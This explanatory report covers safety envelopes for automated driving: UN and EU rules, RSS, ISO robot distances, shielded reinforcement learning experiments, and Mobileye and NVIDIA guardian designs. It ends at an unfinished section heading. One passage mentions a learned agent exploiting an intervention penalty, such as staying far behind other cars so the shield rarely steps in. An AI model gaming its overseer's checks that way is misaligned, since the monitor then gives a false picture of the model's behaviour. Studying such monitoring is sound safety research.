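At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the formula gives 0.83 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. The system may use 3.5 metres of this before it brakes, and it needs the other 8.3 metres to eliminate the closing speed by braking at 6 m/s². If the gap is any larger, a collision counts as a failure of the system.

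The limits assumed for the other driver are harder to see in the formula. The formula has no term for the intruding car's braking because the first condition rules braking out. If the driver cuts in at the limit of 11.8 metres and then brakes gently, at 2 m/s², a system that responds exactly as the formula allows hits the car at a closing speed of 25 km/h. The second condition excludes sudden swerves. If the intruding car's wheel starts half a metre from the marking, it has 0.8 metres to travel, so the rule does not cover a driver who moves sideways at more than 1.1 m/s on average.

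Outside these conditions, the system must still try to minimise the risk, but the regulation does not require it to avoid every collision. Testers can check the result of the UN formula without deciding who was to blame, whereas RSS makes the driver who cuts in responsible for breaking off the manoeuvre.

Delegates could have chosen other values. *ALKS* (2020), an entry in the GlobalAutoRegs database of vehicle regulations, records that Germany presented its reasons for the cut-in requirement in February 2020 and that the working party then discussed the terms of the formula.

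### Lane changes and model drivers

When the system makes a lane change itself and its sensors detect nobody approaching in the next lane, the regulation requires it to assume that a car is just beyond their range, driving 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. The lane change must not force that car to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay one second behind. If the system changes lanes at 100 km/h and the assumed car is travelling at 160 km/h, the sensors must reach 81 metres back.

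RSS treats hidden road users the same way, with a speed limit for each place, and has the same weakness. On a German motorway without a speed limit, a driver may approach from behind at 200 km/h. If they are just out of range when the lane change starts, they have to brake at about 5.5 m/s² to avoid a collision. An amendment adopted in June 2025 allows ordinary lane changes only on roads where the system can judge and cope with the speed of traffic approaching from behind (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025).

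For cut-ins and other emergencies, the regulation also includes two simulated drivers as guidance on which collisions a competent and careful human could prevent. When researchers replayed near-crashes, neither behaved like such a human. One of the two, the Fuzzy Safety Model, compares the gap with a distance calculated by a formula with the same structure as the RSS one. Its formula leaves out acceleration during the response, sets the response time at 0.75 seconds and adds 2 metres for the gap at a standstill. The regulation thus brings a formal safety distance into UN law as a description of careful human driving, but does not require the automated car to keep it.

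### Driverless vehicles in late 2026

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted rules for driverless vehicles that rely much less on formulas than its earlier rules. They require a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests (session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The general standard is that the system must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as good as a competent and careful driver.

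A manufacturer could therefore put an RSS proof into its safety case, but it could also argue from simulation and test driving alone. Either way, it has to convince an assessor that its assumptions about other people are reasonable.

It is still undecided whether those assumptions cover animals. The draft lists animal behaviours in the same detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but its definition of "other road user" excludes animals. The organisation Sentient Futures proposed including them. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the working party postponed the decision.

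The forum adopted two parallel texts. The Global Technical Regulation is for countries such as the United States and China, which have to turn it into national rules before it binds anyone. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in early December, because a treaty notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the new framework was expected to enter into force in about a month, which cannot be right for Regulation 185.

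The European Union has had its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, since 2022. Manufacturers must show that the vehicle can handle specified traffic scenarios and submit their safety concept and safety management to an audit. Germany's approval authority explains in *Test Scenarios* that the national and international rules it applies use the same formula for cut-ins.

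Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. The Act contains no distance formula. Its comparison with human drivers has the advantage of applying to every situation, but someone still has to decide what a careful driver would have done. The two driver models in Regulation 157 differ on when to brake, which shows how hard that decision is.

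China's delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's national regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The China ITS Industry Alliance, an industry body, had adopted RSS more directly, as the framework for its voluntary standard on the safety of automated driving decisions. That standard has been in effect since March 2020.

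### The separation distance for robots

Standards for industrial robots fix the number that the ground-robot proofs leave open. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, covers robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, took over its content. One of the permitted methods is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot must stop before anyone can reach it. The required distance is

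v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

where v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the robot's reaction time, T_s its stopping time and S_s its stopping distance. Nearly every term has a counterpart in the passive safety distance. The last column uses the example robot (1 m/s, braking at 1 m/s², reaction delay of 0.05 seconds) and a person walking at 1.6 m/s.

| What the term covers | ISO/TS 15066 | Passive distance | Example |
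|---|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the robot has stopped | v_h(T_r + T_s) | V(ε + v/b) | 1.68 m |
| Robot moves before it brakes | v_r·T_r | εv | 0.05 m |
| Robot brakes | S_s | v²/2b | 0.50 m |
| Errors in measured positions | Z_d + Z_r | Δp, plus a larger outline for the person | 0 if measurements are exact |
| Arm or hand reaches past the sensor's limit | C | None | Up to about 0.85 m |

The first three terms of the ISO formula come to 2.23 metres, but the passive test requires 2.36 because the proof allows the robot to accelerate during the reaction delay. Using the robot's speed and stopping time at the end of that delay in the ISO formula also gives 2.36 metres. The standard and the proof therefore describe the same envelope, derived independently, except that the standard adds a margin for a person's reach.

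If the robot does not measure how fast people are moving, the specification sets v_h at 1.6 m/s. This is more cautious than the pedestrian clause in UN Regulation 157, which requires the car to avoid a crossing pedestrian only if the pedestrian is moving at up to 5 km/h (1.4 m/s) and the car is going no faster than 60 km/h.

The same standards also permit a method that allows contact while the robot is moving, provided the force and pressure on the person stay below limits for each part of the body. This suits a light arm working next to someone, which could hardly move if it had to keep 2 metres away. The method depends on injury data, which none of the safety envelopes include.

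Driverless trucks in warehouses come under a different standard, ISO 3691-4. In its test for detecting people, the truck has to stop before it touches stationary cylinders, one lying across its path and a thinner one standing upright like a leg. This corresponds to static safety and makes no allowance for a person who walks towards the truck. The standard deals with people in motion mainly through the layout of the site. It calls for half a metre of free space beside the truck's route, and for lower speeds or restricted access where there is less space. These measures are easier to enforce in a warehouse than on a pavement.

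### Who should set the limits

Weast argues that what counts as a safe distance varies by country, so RSS parameters should match what each society expects. Choosing them is therefore a public decision. A manufacturer that picks its own values can also make almost any gap count as safe, because lowering B shortens the required distance without changing the proof.

Common values also matter for a technical reason, because the claim that nobody crashes if everyone complies with RSS holds only if all cars use compatible limits. Suppose one company assumes that cars ahead brake at up to 6 m/s², and another lets its cars brake at up to 8 m/s². With the other values from the RSS example, the first company's car may follow 32 metres behind another car at 100 km/h. If the car ahead is the second company's and brakes at 8 m/s² while the first company's car is still accelerating, they collide at 48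 km/h, even though each has obeyed its own version of the rules.

Fixed values can become outdated and can fit some conditions badly. The UN cut-in formula uses a deceleration of 6 m/s², which is reasonable on dry asphalt but unattainable on ice. This kind of problem led Koopman and colleagues to propose separate limits for different conditions. The table still ends at 60 km/h, which shows how far rules can lag behind the vehicles they cover. In comments on the global draft, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported the draft's focus on performance-based rather than prescriptive requirements.

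Another worry is that one supplier could shape the rules to suit its product. This is a reasonable concern because Weast chaired the IEEE group for a long time while working for Mobileye's parent company, but the outcome gives it only limited support. RSS influenced the standard's vocabulary, but the standard does not prescribe RSS's formulas or values. When Weast stepped down, Francesca Favaro of Waymo became acting chair, with Kevin Gay of Uber as secretary. Leaving the formulas and values open protects competitors, but it also allows two companies to follow the standard while holding incompatible assumptions.

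A regulator can also fix one assumption and leave the rest of the envelope to the manufacturer. Germany's regulation for automated vehicles does this. According to the IEEE overview, it allows a car to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². Even this limit does not cover every car, since three of the six on Weast's list can brake harder.

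## Experiments with envelopes around learning agents

Once the assumed limits are fixed, an envelope can constrain any driver, including a program that learns by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually favours those that earn more. An untrained agent tries almost anything, including unsafe actions such as accelerating towards the car ahead. A shield blocks the unsafe actions and leaves the rest of the driving to the agent.

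### One decision at 100 km/h

Suppose a learned agent is driving 40 metres behind another car, both at 100 km/h. The agent decides every 0.6 seconds and proposes to accelerate at 4 m/s². The other limits are the same as in the RSS example.

The shield works out whether the car could still stop in time if it carried out the proposal for 0.6 seconds and then braked at 6 m/s², while the car ahead braked at 8 m/s² from the start. For a proposed acceleration a, the gap must be at least

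vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − v²/2B

This is the RSS distance with the proposed acceleration in place of the highest possible one.

| Proposed acceleration | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 48.3 m |
| 4 m/s² | 45.1 m |
| 2 m/s² | 38.8 m |
| 0 | 32.7 m |
| −2 m/s² | 26.9 m |
| −6 m/s² | 16.1 m |

The proposal fails because it needs a gap of 45.1 metres. Plain RSS would require braking at any gap below 48.3 metres. The shield can be less strict because it controls what the car does during the response time.

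The shield repeats the check for every nearby road user and allows an action only if it is safe with respect to all of them. If a car is driving alongside in the left lane, for example, the shield rejects any steering that would make the sideways distance unsafe.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways of dealing with unsafe actions:

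- **Masking** removes them before the agent chooses. An agent choosing from the six accelerations in the table could not select 4 or 5 m/s².
- **Projection** changes the proposal to the nearest safe action, here an acceleration of just under 2.4 m/s².
- **Replacement** substitutes some other safe action, such as the fallback of braking at 6 m/s² or a random choice from the safe ones. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the agent can also rank several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked one that passes.

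Masking requires checking every available action, whereas replacement can work with a single action known to be safe. Projection stays closest to the agent's proposed action, but it leaves the car at the edge of the envelope. If the car ahead does brake at 8 m/s² during the next 0.6 seconds, full braking is the only option left. Krasowski and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly shrank the set of safe actions. Small rounding errors could also leave the projection with no solution.

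### Which action gets the credit

If the agent proposes accelerating and the shield brakes instead, the reward for that moment is the result of braking. The learning algorithm still has to attach it to an action. Krasowski and colleagues compare four ways of doing so:

| What the algorithm records | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The proposal, with the reward that followed | The agent has little reason to stop making unsafe proposals |
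| The proposal, with a penalty subtracted | The agent learns to avoid interventions |
| The action carried out, with its reward | The record is accurate, but the agent did not choose the action |
| Both the penalised proposal and the action carried out | The agent gets two lessons from one event |

When a shield overrides the agent, recording the action carried out causes problems for algorithms that assume all their training data come from the agent's current policy. For example, the shield may brake hard when the agent would almost never have done so itself.

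Krasowski and colleagues tested these options on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone that could move only in a vertical plane. They trained each of five learning algorithms ten times. All the shielded agents stayed safe throughout, while the unshielded ones kept violating the safety limits even after their learning had levelled off.

On the drone task, subtracting a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, with both projection and replacement. Agents trained with the penalty received more reward than the average unshielded agent. Without it, the shield had to correct more proposals. This is the best evidence that agents come to rely on a shield, and it shows that a simple change to the reward can reduce that reliance.

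The evidence is limited to simple tasks with no other road users. Krasowski and colleagues warn that in other settings a penalty might need careful tuning, or the agent might exploit it. For instance, a learned driver could avoid nearly all interventions by staying 200 metres behind everyone else.

Some systems are designed to rely on the shield. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) describes a simulated self-parking car in which the learned controller follows a planned path through a car park and the shield keeps the car from hitting pedestrians. Even a controller that has learned its task well may therefore propose driving straight at someone.

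### Shielding during training or only afterwards

An agent that learns on a physical vehicle needs a shield from the first training step. Crashes in a simulator do no harm, so developers can also train the agent there without one and add the shield before the agent drives on the road.

Krasowski and colleagues point out that free exploration can teach the agent more about how the vehicle behaves. But the agent also learns to rely on all its actions being carried out. When the shield later overrides some of them, the car may end up in situations the agent rarely encountered in training, such as a near standstill in a fast lane.

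Several studies found that a shield helps learning, because the agent spends less time on actions that end in a crash. Krasowski and colleagues cite Könighofer and colleagues, whose shields improved both learning speed and performance, and Cheng and colleagues, whose shielded agents learned faster on a pendulum and in car following. In a study of energy systems by Ceusters and colleagues, shielded agents performed better from the start, and replacing unsafe actions with a fixed fallback worked better than replacing them with random safe actions.

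*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) concludes that masking consistently speeds up learning for mobile robots, cars and traffic signals. It also notes that most masking studies either used games and other non-driving simulators or applied fixed rules that ignored the vehicle's current state. The speed-up is therefore well supported for simple tasks but less so for realistic driving.

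A shield has to stay in place after training for its safety guarantee to hold. If the shield masks forbidden actions during training, the agent never tries them, so it doesn't learn how bad they are and could choose them once the shield is removed.

Another approach is to build safety into the training instead of using a shield. In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) trained groups of cars to merge onto a simulated motorway among human-driven vehicles. Their method estimates how much avoidable risk each car causes and corrects its behaviour accordingly. In dense traffic, it reduced the crash rate by 56 per cent compared with the best of the other methods tested. Cars still crashed, however, and the method provides no proved envelope to rule crashes out.

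### A learning cruise control

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer were the first to put a monitor derived from a differential dynamic logic proof around a learning agent. The agent controlled a car following another on a straight road and could brake, accelerate or keep its speed relative to the car ahead. The monitor masked every action that the proved model did not allow.

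After training, the agent was tested from each of 12,848 starting positions in which a crash was still avoidable. A run counted as "steady" if the car neither crashed nor lost touch with the car ahead.

| Training steps | Shield | Crashed | Fell behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| | Yes | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 10,000 | No | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| | Yes | 0 | 12,538 | 310 |
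| 100,000 | No | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| | Yes | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |

The shield eliminated crashes, as the proof guarantees when the simulated cars behave as modelled. But the comparison exaggerates the shield's practical value, because the unshielded agent still crashed from 82 per cent of the starting positions after 100,000 steps.

The shielded car fell behind from at least 96 per cent of the positions. According to the paper's text, shielded agents fell behind less often than unshielded ones, but its table shows the opposite. With the shield, most runs that would have ended in a crash ended with the car too far back instead.

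The unshielded runs suggest that poor learning, rather than a tight envelope, explains this lack of progress. After 100,000 steps, only 3 per cent of the unshielded runs that avoided a crash were steady, compared with 4 per cent of all the shielded runs, so the agent had not learned to follow well with or without the shield. The model also permits a car to keep dropping back for ever, so the proof does not guarantee progress.

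### Lane changes with worst-case prediction

A car changing lanes must account for several others at once. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff trained agents on the highD recordings of German motorways. For each task, they removed one car from a recording and had the agent drive from that car's starting point to its final position, which took about 12 seconds. The agent could change lanes to the left or right, or stay in its lane.

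Before each choice, the safety layer calculates every position that the surrounding vehicles could reach over the next few seconds. It then plans a path ending in full braking for each of the agent's options, and masks any option whose path could overlap with one of those positions. If no option passes, a cruise control with its own safety proof takes over. RSS might require a car to break off a lane change, but this car can't do so once the change has begun, so the check has to cover the whole manoeuvre in advance.

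Agents trained with the layer caused no collisions in training or in the final tests, and they learned faster than agents without it, which needed three million training steps. In a preliminary comparison, the best unshielded algorithm reached its goal in 93.5 per cent of the test cases.

As in RSS, the prediction is a worst case only within assumed limits. These come from what vehicles can physically do and from traffic rules, such as the ban on driving backwards on a motorway. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) describes the method as covering all "acceptable" behaviour, including that of road users who may be hidden from view.

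highD contains so few emergencies that its recorded drivers tested these limits only mildly. They also followed their recorded paths and could not react to the learned car. This makes the task harder in one way, since nobody slows down to let the car in, but nobody speeds up to close a gap either.

The agent's reward penalises following too closely, but the penalty starts at a much shorter distance than RSS requires. The calculation uses a reaction time of 0.32 seconds and maximum braking of 11.5 m/s² for both cars, which gives 8.9 metres at 100 km/h. This distance is safe only if the agent's car can brake as hard as the one ahead.

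In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff extend the approach to junctions and lane changes in cities. Wang and Althoff's method keeps an emergency path ready for each manoeuvre the agent proposes.

Other shields are based on likely behavior rather than the worst case. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) masks actions on the assumption that others will keep their speed or do whatever is most probable. The agent can then use smaller gaps, but a driver who does something unlikely can still cause a crash despite the mask.

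### The price of late information

Sensors and software take time to process measurements, so a shield may be working with old information. Cano Córdoba measured the effect of this delay using a robot that collects treasures in a grid of corridors while a child chases it. The shield has to prevent any contact, wherever the child may have moved since the last observation.

The table compares masking with replacement, using averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each. The replacement results are for the version that chooses the safe action leaving the robot farthest, in steps, from any unsafe state.

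| Delay | Score, masking | Score, replacement | Interventions, masking | Interventions, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 50.1 | 42.5 | 117 | 91 |
| 1 step | 36.0 | 34.3 | 150 | 108 |
| 2 steps | 34.6 | 31.5 | 160 | 114 |
| 3 steps | 30.2 | 26.8 | 182 | 122 |

With masking, a delay of three steps cut the score by 40 per cent. This is stronger evidence about progress than the cruise-control experiment, because only the delay changed. Late information forces the shield to allow for more possible positions of the child, which leaves the robot fewer safe moves. However, the robot followed a fixed program, and an agent that learned under the shield might find better routes.

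Masking scored higher than replacement at every delay, whereas Krasowski and colleagues found the reverse on average in their drone task. The best method probably depends on the kind of actions available. The robot chooses from a short list of moves, so a mask can simply delete the unsafe ones. The drone's actions vary continuously, and the mask could represent the safe ones only as a box, which may have excluded many safe actions.

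Cano Córdoba also tested the delay-resistant shields in the driving simulator CARLA, using CARLA's standard driver program, altered to be reckless. In one test, the program approached a junction at the same time as another car, and in the other, it approached pedestrians at a crossing. The shield assumed that a pedestrian could move 1 metre in any direction every half second, so each half-second of delay added a metre of uncertainty. The junction tests had no collisions, even with information up to 1.5 seconds old, but the shield had to brake earlier and for longer.

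### Shielding against an emergency brake

Cano Córdoba simulated the self-parking car with a shield working alongside an ordinary automatic emergency brake, which reacts only to the expected time to collision. The 20 simulated scenes lasted 20 seconds each, had pedestrians placed at random, and would have ended in a collision without a safety system.

| | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
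|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time emergency brake was active | 19% | 8% | – |
| Average use of brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Average distance to pedestrian | 4.20 m | 3.95 m | 4.07 m |
| Average distance to goal | 13.2 m | 14.2 m | 12.8 m |
| Average jerk | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ |

The shield more than halved the use of the emergency brake, because it intervened earlier. On its own, it also made the ride smoother. But the two systems together used the brake pedal more than either did alone, and the car ended up further from its goal on average. Adding one cautious system to another may therefore reduce the car's progress, although the distances to the goal varied too much between scenes for 20 runs to establish this.

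Cano Córdoba reports no collision counts, so the comparison mainly covers comfort and efficiency. The comparison also lacks a run without any safety system, so it doesn't show how much speed the car lost by using one.

The car uses a separate shield for each pedestrian and carries out only actions that every shield allows. This keeps the calculations manageable, but in theory two pedestrians could leave the car with no permitted action, if it had to accelerate to avoid one and brake to avoid the other. Unlike RSS, the method does not rule this out, although it never happened in the experiments.

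### Shields that accept some risk

The self-parking car's shield does not guarantee safety in the worst case. It uses a model of how likely pedestrians are to move in each direction and rejects an action only if

chance of avoiding a collision after the action < λ × best achievable chance

where λ is a threshold between 0 and 1. This makes the envelope more permissive, since the car need not stop for every movement a pedestrian could conceivably make.

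These shields let small risks add up. If λ is 0.99, each decision may give up 1 per cent of the remaining chance of avoiding a collision. After 100 decisions that each use the full allowance, only 37 per cent of the original chance could be left. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that shields of this type do not guarantee any overall level of safety.

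They also prove that no shield can keep the total risk below a limit and still allow every agent that respects the limit. For example, suppose a robot enters one of two corridors with equal probability, each corridor has a shortcut on which a collision is certain, and the limit on the risk of collision is 50 per cent. An agent that takes the shortcut only in the left corridor stays within the limit, as does one that takes it only in the right. A shield that allows both agents has to allow both shortcuts, so it also allows an agent that takes the shortcut in either corridor and is certain to crash.

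The shield observes only what the robot does in the corridor it has entered. If the shield allows both shortcuts, the third agent crashes. If it blocks either one, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit. Shields based on the worst case avoid this dilemma because they can check whether each action leads to a state from which the vehicle can still stay safe. Heck and colleagues propose shields that start out cautious and allow more as they process records of the agent's behaviour, without exceeding the accepted risk.

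The probabilities may also be wrong. If brakes worked in all of 50 trials, the simplest estimate of their failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be almost 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that shields built on such single estimates can violate the safety requirement. Their shield is instead designed for the worst case within the range of probabilities that fit the data. It restricts the agent heavily at first, but the agent's reward recovers as more data narrow the range. The guarantee still holds only with the chosen level of confidence.

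### When the model is wrong

Runs in which everything matches the proved model reveal little about traffic. Tests in which something departs from the model are more informative.

Fulton and Platzer repeated their cruise-control experiment with a disturbance that abruptly changed the gap in 5 per cent of the steps. Of the 12,848 starting positions, between 3 and 7 led to crashes for the shielded agents, and more than 10,500 did for the unshielded ones. When the disturbance occurred in half of the steps, crashes under the shield rose to 41. They attribute all the crashes in the 5 per cent test to the disturbance. This supports the view that the remaining collisions come from broken assumptions, at least in a simulation where the researchers know which assumption they broke.

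When the monitor in Fulton and Platzer's system detects that the model has failed, the system lets the agent take any action, on the grounds that the list of safe actions came from a model that no longer applies. Most shields would switch to a fallback manoeuvre instead. Lifting the restriction could help if the agent has learned to cope with such situations, but it could also allow an inexperienced agent to accelerate when doing so is most dangerous. When Fulton and Platzer rewarded the agent for returning to conditions that the model covers, crashes under the strongest disturbance fell from 41 to 34.

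In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) deal with the problem by starting from several models. The agent may take only actions that are safe under every model that still fits its observations. For example, a car whose brakes may be either good or worn starts by keeping the longer distance that worn brakes require. If it then slows down faster than worn brakes would allow, it can discard the worn-brake model and follow more closely. The agent can also choose actions that help it rule out models sooner. The guarantee holds only if one of the models is right the whole time, so it does not cover a fault that was left out of the models.

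Simplifying a model can also leave gaps in the safety proof. To calculate shields for CARLA, Cano Córdoba rounded positions to 2 metres and speeds to 1 m/s. As a result, the car sometimes entered states for which the shield had no safe action. No safety violation followed, but the proof no longer applied at those moments. A finer grid would reduce the problem but require more computation. Calculating the junction shield already took 167 seconds with a delay of 1.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds without delay.

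Perception errors are another plausible cause of collisions, but these experiments give little evidence of how often they would occur, because the software received the positions and speeds of other road users directly. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls learning from such hand-made descriptions of the scene a major drawback of existing methods. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the perception system needs its own verification, to show that its errors stay within known bounds.

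Tests on physical machines are also rare. Of the 47 provably safe learning methods in the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, researchers had tried only about half a dozen on hardware, including a small racing car and a robot arm that projected its movements to avoid collisions. The survey also lists Thumm and Althoff's replacement method for robot arms, which they tested in a detailed simulator.

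## How manufacturers use envelopes around learned drivers

Companies that sell or operate automated vehicles have the same problem as researchers who shield learning agents. A learned planner may propose something dangerous, and nobody can rule this out by inspecting the planner. Mobileye, NVIDIA, Waymo and the driverless-truck company Aurora all say their software checks a planned movement before the vehicle carries it out. Nearly everything known about these checks comes from the companies' own papers, blog posts and product pages, some of which are marketing.

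### Mobileye's route from paper to product

Mobileye designed RSS for driverless cars. Two years after the 2017 paper, Dagan (2019), an executive vice president at the company, wrote that Mobileye could also apply RSS to driver assistance immediately. It is hard to tell how widely it has done so. Popa (2026) reports in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* that more than 230 million cars contain Mobileye technology, but that total covers 25 years of cameras, chips and software, much of it older than RSS.

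For driverless cars, Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023) describes RSS as the basis of the driving policy, the software that chooses manoeuvres. Mobileye says the car continually works out the reasonable worst case instead of every possible future, which takes little enough computation to run on the company's own compact chips.

Mobileye calls its architecture for driverless cars Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary system plans a path, the guardian checks it against the RSS rules, and the fallback system takes over if the guardian rejects it. The primary can be a learned planner because the guardian checks only the path. The car follows a dangerous path only if at least two of the three parts fail. Either the primary plans a dangerous path and the guardian accepts it, or the guardian rejects a good path and the fallback plans a dangerous one.

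As with Mobileye's three perception systems, the benefit depends on the primary and the guardian failing independently. Suppose the primary plans a dangerous path once in 1,000 hours and the guardian misses one in 1,000 of these paths. The car then follows a dangerous path from the primary about once in a million hours. But if 1 per cent of the dangerous paths result from a perception error that also causes the guardian to miss them, the car follows one about once in 90,000 hours.

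The average time between failures is a common safety benchmark that is easy to understand and measure, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) do not consider it sufficient in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*. According to *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, an online summary of Mobileye's technical paper, the company also requires that the car take no unreasonable risks and that its provider disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risks.

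An average can hide a serious fault. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* (Topan, Anand and colleagues) repeats Philip Koopman's example of a system that has a better overall record than human drivers, but most of whose accidents involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests.

The RSS formulas are public, but neither the 2023 description nor Mobileye's current RSS page gives the values that the company's cars use in them. An outsider therefore can't check whether a particular car allows for the car ahead braking at 6 or 8 m/s².

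Mobileye also says that a car following the five rules will never cause an accident, and it invites outsiders to find a situation such a car could not handle. Because the rules are public, Koopman and colleagues were able to discover that the original distance formula fails when the rear car brakes better than the front one. Mobileye's product descriptions do not show whether its cars use a corrected version.

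Mobileye's robotaxi business was still at an early stage in late 2026. Volkswagen's mobility company MOIA uses its technology, according to InsideEVs' *Mobileye, Supplier Of Robotaxi Tech, Is Launching Its Own Robotaxi Fleet*. In June, Mobileye announced that it would also operate its own ride-hailing service, starting in one US city in 2027 (Gasgoo's *Mobileye announces plans for a vertically integrated Robotaxi service* (2026)). The service would compete with some of Mobileye's customers and give the company direct access to records of how its check performs without a driver.

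A Volkswagen robotaxi does not necessarily run Mobileye's software, however. In November, May Mobility announced plans to fit its own system to 10,000 Volkswagen ID. Buzz vans over five years. Stumpf writes in *The VW ID. Buzz Is Getting A New Job As A Robotaxi* that this system predicts several ways traffic might develop over the next ten seconds and chooses the one that best suits the situation. This is a planning method, which a separate envelope could still limit.

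### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field and its successor

NVIDIA presented the Safety Force Field in 2019 as a layer that could go over any driving software. Ng, in *DRIVE Labs*, describes it as an independent supervisor for a human or automated driver. It checks the chosen steering and braking in real time. If they are unsafe, it substitutes the combination closest to the driver's plan that is at least as safe as the safety procedure, which is a form of projection. The correction may include steering, for example onto a clear hard shoulder when braking alone would not be enough.

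Nistér and colleagues describe in words what they assume about people. The safety procedure for an inattentive pedestrian can be to run in any direction as fast as possible, so safety depends only on a limit to the pedestrian's speed, as in the ground-robot proofs. An additional check, called Last Safe Arrival, does not rely on pedestrians seeing the car before it is in their path. The software also allows for unseen road users behind parked vehicles, moving at up to a "reasonable" speed that NVIDIA does not specify.

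NVIDIA later gave developers a working example, *Safety Force Field Sample*, in a software toolkit marked for test and development only. In it, only the developer's own vehicle corrects its controls. The example shows that the method runs as software, but not that any car on sale uses it.

NVIDIA has since moved towards end-to-end driving, in which one large neural network turns sensor data directly into a planned path. When the company launched its Halos safety system in March 2025, Marco Pavone, who leads its research on automated vehicles, said that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". Engineers can no longer verify perception, prediction and planning separately and then combine the results.

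NVIDIA runs conventional software beside the learned driver. A diagram in a product brief (NVIDIA, 2025) shows sensor data going to both the learned driver, an end-to-end model, and a modular stack with separate components for perception, prediction and planning. Guardrails, which also receive warnings of anomalies and uncertainty, then validate the learned plan or send the modular stack's plan to the controls instead.

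The modular stack has its own perception, so it may detect a pedestrian whom the end-to-end model has missed. But both use the same sensor data, so neither can respond to someone who does not appear in it. The brief does not explain how the guardrails decide that a plan is unsafe. They need to reject it while the fallback plan can still stop the car in time.

It is unclear whether the Safety Force Field is still part of this design. NVIDIA's safety report of March 2025 does not mention it, and NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says only that "independent safety checks" accompany the learned driver. In June 2026, NVIDIA described its guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions and listed automatic emergency braking and lane-departure warnings among the safety features. A deterministic function always produces the same output from the same input, which makes it easier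 to test but does not make it safe. An emergency brake also acts later than an envelope would.

### The Mercedes programme

NVIDIA's driving software debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. NVIDIA says the software pairs a safety-certified perception and planning stack with an end-to-end stack that runs Alpamayo, a model that can output step-by-step explanations of its driving decisions.

Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" and classical driving tools among the parts of the full system. Huang said the work with Mercedes had taken several thousand people at least five years. He expected the car to be on the road in the first quarter of 2026.

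Ola Källenius, the chief executive of Mercedes, said he had driven for more than an hour through fairly heavy traffic without interruption. He called the car's software a very sophisticated Level 2 system, which means a human driver must supervise it and step in when necessary. A good record in these cars would therefore show that the software and driver work safely together, but not how safe the guardrails would be without a driver.

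For driverless cars, Topan and colleagues base the safety case mainly on statistics. They put typical targets at one fatal failure in 10 million to 100 million hours of driving. One of their example requirements, for a supervised system, is at most one serious traffic conflict in 20,000 hours when crossing junctions. At exactly that rate, a system would have a 5 per cent chance (e⁻³) of driving 60,000 hours without a conflict. A conflict-free record of that length therefore supports, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that the system meets the requirement.

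Fatal failures are far too rare to test for in this way, so NVIDIA relies heavily on simulation. It replays recorded drives to measure how far the simulator departs from what happened on the road. It uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to work out which obstacles matter for safety in a simulated drive. In this role, the mathematics behind safety envelopes helps assess the learned driver but does not restrict what it can do on the road.

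### Aurora's fixed rules

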